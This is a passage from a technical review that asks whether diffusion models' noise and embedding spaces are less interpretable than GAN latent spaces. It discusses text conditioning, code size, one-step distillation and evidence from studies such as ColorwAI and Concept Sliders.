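These figures suggest jitter more than a smooth bend. If the CLIP vectors were independent random points e_1, e_2, e_3 and so on around a fixed centre, consecutive steps would have an average cosine of about −0.5, because e_2 − e_1 and e_3 − e_2 share the point e_2 with opposite signs. Closely spaced points on a smooth curve would give a cosine near 1. Even so, equal steps in the prompt clearly do not correspond to equal steps in CLIP's space, so evenly spaced CLIP directions may not be evenly spaced for the diffusion model.

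### Do these codes explain the diffusion model?

One objection is that all this work interprets something other than denoising. Zeng and colleagues argue that directions in text embeddings "primarily reflect language priors" and reveal little about the model's internal structure. If the text encoder places "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman", a direction may only reflect that association between words.

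Moving to the bottleneck does not fully answer the objection. SCALEX records its vectors from a prediction that starts with pure noise, so nearly everything those vectors contain about a doctor must come from the prompt. The match with the generated images shows that the association reaches the output, but it could have begun in the text encoder. Comparing the bottleneck distances with distances between the text embeddings would help show where the association began.

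There is better evidence that ELROND's results reflect the denoiser and not only language, because its gradients pass through the denoiser. A change in the embedding that has no effect on the denoiser's output contributes nothing to those gradients, however meaningful it is in language. The test with coloured shapes used no language. Diffusion autoencoders do not depend on language either, since their encoder learns only from the denoising error. But the encoder and denoiser train together, so we cannot infer from a meaningful z_sem what x_T means in an ordinary diffusion model.

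Much of the same criticism applies to GAN research. StyleGAN's mapping network was also an addition, and researchers value W partly because that network rearranges the original Gaussian codes. InterFaceGAN and GANSpace identify vectors that change the output, but they don't explain how the synthesis layers turn a code into a smile. By that standard, z_sem is a fair counterpart to W. A text embedding is a weaker one because more of the image depends on the noise.

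The objection still holds for anyone who wants to understand the denoising path itself. A fixed code spares the user from choosing a timestep, but its influence varies from step to step. In Skierś and colleagues' measurements, the gradients were largest at the highest noise levels. Sammani and colleagues' prompt-switching experiments also suggest that the influence varies. The denoiser receives the same vector at every step but uses it for different parts of the picture as the noise falls.

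## Is iteration itself the cause?

A diffusion autoencoder denoises over many steps, yet its 512-number code has directions that control age, gender and smiling. Iteration therefore doesn't rule out a GAN-like code. It might still make one less likely to arise, but measuring that effect would require two models that differ only in their number of steps. The models people usually compare differ in at least five other ways.

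| How diffusion models often differ from StyleGAN | Comparison that would isolate the difference | Has anyone made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise as large as the image | Two single-pass generators, one with a short code and one with an image-sized code | Partly, with an invertible network |
| No forced bottleneck | The same denoiser with and without a compact code | Roughly, with the diffusion autoencoder |
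| Codes laid out as a grid | The same GAN with a single vector and with a grid of vectors | Partly |
| Text conditioning | The same model trained with and without prompts | Apparently not, but text-to-image GANs offer clues |
| Broader training data | A GAN and a diffusion model trained on the same images | Yes, for museum textiles |

Researchers who blame iteration often blame other features of diffusion models as well. Zeng and colleagues mention that the models take several conditioning inputs, and *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) mentions the complex control mechanisms that developers add to the models.

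### The size and layout of the code

A normalizing flow is a generator built from invertible layers, so its code has as many numbers as its image. It runs once per image, which makes it a good way to test the effect of code size without repeated denoising. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Badrinath, Bhalla et al., 2024) compared five generators of celebrity faces, including a flow, a StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, so the flow and the diffusion model both had codes of 12,288 numbers.

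The researchers trained linear classifiers on the codes of labelled photographs and tested each on 200 others, half of which had the attribute. The classifiers for gender and heavy make-up were about 80% accurate on the flow's codes. A flat boundary can therefore separate some attributes in an image-sized Gaussian code. Such a boundary isn't necessarily useful for editing, but Badrinath and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found editing directions in flows.

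The diffusion model's codes did poorly, but this is weak evidence about x_T because Badrinath and colleagues made the codes by adding heavy noise to the photographs instead of inverting them. The noise destroyed much of the information about each face. Repeating the test with DDIM inversion would be fairer, since DDIM and a flow both match each image with one noise array, but only DDIM runs its network many times.

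A grid of codes doesn't prevent disentanglement either. *Disentangled Image Generation Through Structured Noise Injection* (2020) describes a GAN with a separate random code for each cell of the generator's input array, a 2 by 2 set of codes for larger regions, and one code for the whole picture. This let users control local features separately from global ones, and the foreground object separately from the background style. H-space doesn't separate local and global codes, so its difficulties may come from how it mixes them.

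The diffusion autoencoder is the best test of whether the missing bottleneck is the cause. It denoises in steps, as DDIM does, but it also has a compact code, which made blends between photographs far smoother than DDIM's. The opposite test would use a single-pass generator with the architecture of a current diffusion model. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) comes close with a GAN that uses plain transformers and trains on the same kind of compressed arrays as latent diffusion. Nobody appears to have compared this GAN's latent directions with those of a diffusion transformer.

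### Text prompts and varied images

In a text-to-image model, much of the meaning comes from outside the denoiser. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) used simple regression models to predict object attributes from Stable Diffusion's internal representations, and compared the predictions with human annotations. They traced the successful predictions to CLIP's text encoding rather than to denoising, and found that attributes became harder to tell apart as denoising went on. They concluded that the diffusion process acts as a visual decoder.

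This may explain why the noise in these models mainly affects composition. But the study doesn't show what the same denoiser would have learned without text. Face models without prompts have bottleneck directions for smiling and age, though their training images are also much less varied.

A text-to-image GAN uses prompts and varied data, as text-to-image diffusion models do, but generates images without iteration. Kang, Zhu and colleagues (*Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, 2023) built GigaGAN, a text-to-image GAN with a billion parameters, and trained it on two very large collections of captioned web images. Its mapping network combines a random code of 128 numbers with the prompt to produce w.

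In sample images from a text-to-image GAN, users could combine the coarse style of one picture with the fine style of another. Changing the prompt while keeping the random code fixed gave similar layouts. The noise in a text-to-image diffusion model has much the same effect as this code, which suggests that the separate roles of prompt and random input come from using a prompt and don't require iteration.

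The GigaGAN paper suggests that StyleGAN's editing methods should carry over, but it doesn't test InterFaceGAN, GANSpace or SeFa. They may not carry over, because GigaGAN's w depends on the prompt, so a direction found with one prompt may not work with another. GigaGAN's training also leaves out the StyleGAN2 penalty that smooths the latent space. A search for directions in GigaGAN would show how much of StyleGAN's success depends on narrow data.

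### ColorwAI: a GAN and a diffusion model trained on the same textiles

The closest head-to-head comparison uses no text and trains the GAN and the diffusion model on the same data. In *ColorwAI*, Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma (2024) trained a diffusion model and StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller datasets, on 12,918 pictures of textiles from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Victoria and Albert Museum. They then looked for directions that would change a textile's main colour to each of 19 colours.

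They applied InterFaceGAN, StyleSpace's ranking of individual numbers and their own method, ShapleyVec, to both models. ShapleyVec starts with a boundary like InterFaceGAN's and estimates how much each number in the code contributes to the classification. It keeps the most important numbers and fits a second boundary using only those.

For each direction, the researchers chose the strongest edit that kept about three-quarters of the image's structural similarity to the original. They then edited 100 codes, leaving out images that already had the target colour. The exact score is the share of edited images whose main colour became the target. The relaxed score also gives partial credit for a nearby hue.

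| Method | StyleGAN, exact | Diffusion, exact | StyleGAN, relaxed | Diffusion, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.243 (0.14) | 0.253 (0.41) | 0.860 | 0.901 |
| ShapleyVec | 0.287 (0.18) | 0.194 (0.36) | 0.890 | 0.883 |
| StyleSpace | 0.200 (0.18) | 0.247 (0.43) | 0.874 | 0.890 |

*Standard deviations in brackets*

On average, the two models did about equally well. StyleGAN's best exact score was 0.287 and the diffusion model's was 0.253. With only 19 colours, this gap of 0.034 has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily be due to chance. Schaerf and colleagues attribute the large standard deviations to differences between colours.

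The two models differ more clearly in their standard deviations. The diffusion model's StyleSpace scores average 0.247 with a standard deviation of about 0.43, the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. A standard deviation that high requires nearly every score to be close to 0 or 1, so the edits must have worked nearly every time for about a quarter of the colours and almost never for the rest. By contrast, most of StyleGAN's directions worked some of the time. The paper also reports that edits to the diffusion model tended to produce certain colours whatever the target was.

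#### Why the colour directions differed

Schaerf and colleagues also measured the angles between the colour directions. In StyleGAN, beiges were close to yellows, yellows to oranges, and blues to greens. In the diffusion model's h-space, the most similar directions included a blue and some orange-yellow tones. They attribute StyleGAN's more natural arrangement to its smaller space and its single code, whereas a diffusion model has many timesteps and skip connections. Their experiment cannot separate these causes.

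The size of h-space alone might explain the odd similarities between its colour directions. It had about 18,000 dimensions, compared with 512 for W, but each model had only 1,000 labelled codes, or about 53 per colour. In 18,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Many different boundaries fit equally well, so the chosen direction may reflect chance features of the sample, even if the space is well organised. Reducing h-space to 512 dimensions with PCA first, or labelling about 35 times as many images, would make the comparison fairer.

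The timing of the edits also put the diffusion model at a disadvantage. Schaerf and colleagues changed StyleGAN's code before the generator made any of the image, but they edited the diffusion model at timestep 350, when the textile's pattern was already visible. They tried timesteps between 100 and 500 and chose 350 to balance colour change against preserving the pattern.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, however, a model settled overall colours before timestep 675. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar order in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by measuring how uncertain an attribute remains as noise falls. Uncertainty about a change such as "with blue walls" fell early, while uncertainty about whether there was a cat or a window lasted longer. The textile edits may therefore have come too late to change the overall colour. This would explain why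 StyleGAN's edits changed colours and shapes more vividly, while the diffusion edits kept the pattern and recoloured details.

This is a real drawback of iteration, because StyleGAN has no timestep to choose, but it doesn't show that the diffusion model lacks good colour directions. StyleGAN's codes also came from random sampling, while the diffusion model's came from DDIM inversion of real photographs, which introduces errors. Schaerf and colleagues recommend further tests with methods such as Asyrp, which edits over many steps.

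### Colour in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses images before diffusion and expands them afterwards, works in one pass each way. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) encoded 300 images, each a single colour. They averaged each compressed array over its locations, leaving four numbers per image, and ran PCA on the results.

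The first three components explained 54.6%, 31.7% and 13.5% of the variance, or more than 99% in total. The first mostly followed brightness. The second ran from green to magenta and the third from blue to orange, and together they arranged hues roughly in a circle. We should expect three components, since three numbers are enough to describe a uniform colour. The circular arrangement is more informative because it means similar hues have similar codes.

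The third and fourth channels held most of the information about hue, but hue was not fully separated from shape. When Arias and colleagues encoded grey patterns and kept only one channel, the first recovered 72% of the structural similarity achieved with all four, and the fourth recovered 56%. Changing the fourth channel to alter colour could therefore affect shape too.

The studies differ in too many ways to show that iteration causes the contrast between this tidy colour circle and the odd colour similarities in the textile model. Arias and colleagues analysed four numbers per plain image from a network trained to preserve colours, while the textile study analysed about 18,000 numbers per patterned image from a network trained to predict noise.

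The autoencoder's orderly treatment of colour may not extend to other concepts. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) states that distances and directions in the compressed arrays of Stable Diffusion XL do not correspond to visual attributes. The paper gives this as a reason for measuring images with CLIP instead, not as an experimental result. The two accounts could both be right, because a space can arrange average colours neatly without having a direction for an attribute such as a smile.

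### One-step generators as a test

If iteration were the main obstacle, a one-step diffusion model should be much easier to interpret. Developers often make such models by distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher".

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDIM and saved many pairs of starting noise and finished images. They then trained a one-step generator, Diffusion2GAN, to turn each noise array into its matching image. A discriminator helped make the results more realistic. Diffusion2GAN generates an image in 0.09 seconds, compared with 2.59 seconds for 50 steps of Stable Diffusion.

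Many different images could begin from nearly the same noise. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) explains that a student trained to predict real images directly from heavy noise learns to average the possible images. The teacher's pairs avoid this by giving the student one target for each noise array.

A perfect student would satisfy

G(x_T) = x_0

for every x_T, where x_0 is the teacher's image. Differentiating both sides shows that the two models also have the same Jacobian:

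∂G/∂x_T = J_1 · J_2 · … · J_T

The student would therefore have the same leading directions in the noise as its teacher, and a step in any given direction would have the same effect in both models. The steep boundary in the two-cluster example would also remain. Diffusion2GAN is a GAN in that it trains with a discriminator and generates in one pass, but its noise is a grid of 16,384 numbers, and it has no equivalent of W.

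In practice, students copy their teachers only approximately, and closely matching images don't guarantee closely matching derivatives. In sample images, Diffusion2GAN followed its teacher's noise-to-image map more closely than SDXL-Lightning did. Some distillation methods match only the overall distribution of the teacher's images, so the student can assign images to noise differently. The resulting noise space could be more orderly, but these methods don't optimize for that.

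#### One-step models without a teacher

MeanFlow models, which *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* introduced in 2025, can learn to generate in one step without a finished teacher. An ordinary flow-matching model learns the velocity v at each point on the path from noise to image. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) instead trains a network to predict u, the average velocity over a stretch of the path. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) gives the one-step sampling formula as

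z_0 = z_1 − u(z_1, 0, 1)

where z_1 is the noise and z_0 the image. Since u is the average of v over the whole path, subtracting it leads to the same endpoint as following v in many tiny steps. An ideal MeanFlow model therefore has the same noise-to-image map as the corresponding multi-step model, even though it never copied one.

The method also works without an autoencoder. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 2.22 on ImageNet at 256 by 256, using a network that generates pixels directly in one step. Such a model would be ideal for testing the effect of image-sized noise without iteration. But published work on these models has focused on speed and image quality, and there seems to be no direct measurement of how interpretable their noise directions are.

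A related experiment suggests that simplifying the path is not enough to make a model interpretable. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* converts a flow's curved path into a linear system in a learned space and edits images by changing the system's components. These edits had visible, meaningful effects when training included an extra consistency loss, but no visible effect without it.

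#### What a single step does simplify

One-step generation produces a single set of activations instead of one for every timestep. A researcher no longer has to match features between timesteps or choose when to edit, and can compute the full Jacobian's leading directions with far less work. Surkov and colleagues took advantage of this by training their sparse autoencoders on one-step generations.

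Distillation also seems to preserve much of what the denoiser has learned about concepts. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) trained Concept Sliders on Stable Diffusion XL and applied them, without further training, to four distilled versions that need only a few sampling steps. They measured how much each slider changed the image's CLIP score for the intended attribute.

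| Model | Age slider | Smile slider | Muscular slider | Lego slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 19.7% | 34.6% | 32.2% |
| DMD | 17.8% | 21.4% | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| LCM | 27.1% | 19.5% | 33.8% | 26.0% |
| Turbo | 19.0% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Lightning | 24.8% | 14.0% | 33.2% | 29.7% |

The sliders worked about as well in the distilled models as in the original, which suggests that cutting the number of steps neither created nor destroyed the relevant concepts. However, a slider changes the network's weights rather than moving the noise in a particular direction, and the sliders' scores don't measure unwanted changes to other attributes.

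The transfer is plausible because a student's weights stay closely related to its teacher's. *WaDi* (2026) compared one-step students with their teachers and found that differences in the directions of the weight vectors mattered much more than differences in their lengths. A matrix with 30% of the full rank captured 93% of the change in direction.

Distillation can also weaken the influence of the starting noise. Gandikota and Bau note that distilled models tend to make similar images from different noise. They found that these models set an image's structure in the first step, while the original model needs about 30% of its steps. Using the original for the first of four steps and the distilled model for the rest improved the FID from 15.52 to 10.79, better than the original's 12.74 over 50 steps. So although a distilled model may have fewer activations to examine, its noise space may also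 be less useful to explore.

### Advantages of diffusion models for interpretation

#### Watching an image form

Iteration gives researchers many chances to see what the model is doing, because the predicted clean image, P_t, is available at every timestep and takes almost no extra computation to view. Gandikota and Bau used it to study a picture that Stable Diffusion XL made from the prompt "Image of dog and cat sitting on sofa". The final picture had only a dog, but an intermediate prediction showed a cat's face.

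They describe this as the model dropping the cat. A more cautious reading is that P_t shows an average of the images still plausible at that noise level, so a faint cat may mean only that some of those images contained one. Even so, the prediction shows that information about the cat in the prompt had reached the denoiser, which the finished image alone could not reveal. Researchers can also use it to decide which steps to examine for the cause of the error.

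A single-pass GAN also has intermediate layers, and some GANs turn them into pictures. GigaGAN's generator, for example, outputs a series of images from 4 by 4 to 64 by 64 pixels. But these are versions at different resolutions, while a diffusion model gives a full-size prediction at every step. Intermediate levels are appealing enough that *Trajectory Forcing* adds a series of them to a one-step method, running from coarse to fine, and a decoder can turn them into pictures.

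#### Codes for real photographs

DDIM inversion gives researchers a code for nearly any photograph, so they can study real images that people have already labelled. Standard GANs have no encoder, so Badrinath and colleagues had to generate a separate set of faces to include a GAN in their comparison. Schaerf and colleagues likewise used labelled photographs of textiles for the diffusion model but had to label generated images for StyleGAN. Errors in the inverted noise can still lead researchers to the wrong editing directions, so the advantage is greater for reconstructing photographs than for editing them.

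#### The same noise in different models

Another advantage is that separately trained diffusion models often turn the same noise array into similar images. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. Given the same noise, all four models made similar faces. The images from models with different training sets were closer to each other than to the nearest training photographs, so memorisation cannot explain the similarity.

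GANs have no such agreement, for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose that G is a trained generator and Q is a rotation of its latent space. Rotating a Gaussian code gives another Gaussian code, so the generator

G′(z) = G(Qz)

produces exactly the same distribution of images as G. GAN training judges only that distribution, and has no reason to prefer one version over the other. A vector that adds age in one GAN may do something unrelated in another. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can partly remove this freedom by using the leading directions of each generator's average Jacobian as its axes. In earlier work on face GANs, some of those axes had similar meanings across models.

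A diffusion model has less freedom than a GAN because the data and the noising process determine the ideal denoiser. Wang and colleagues found that the formula for Gaussian data, which uses only the mean and covariance of the training images, predicted much of what the trained networks generated. When they gave two training sets different means or variances, the models trained on them agreed much less with each other. Agreement also depends on having enough data, since models trained on 1,000 images or fewer mostly reproduced their training photographs.

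A researcher can also compute directions from the same covariance before training any model. In sample images, changing the noise along the principal components of the data suppressed background structure or reduced particular variations in the faces. These directions mostly describe broad visual patterns, and Wang and colleagues did not test how well the directions separate named attributes.

This consistency doesn't require many steps at generation time. A one-step student that copies its teacher's map would preserve it, as would an ideal MeanFlow model, but neither would provide a step-by-step record of how the image formed.
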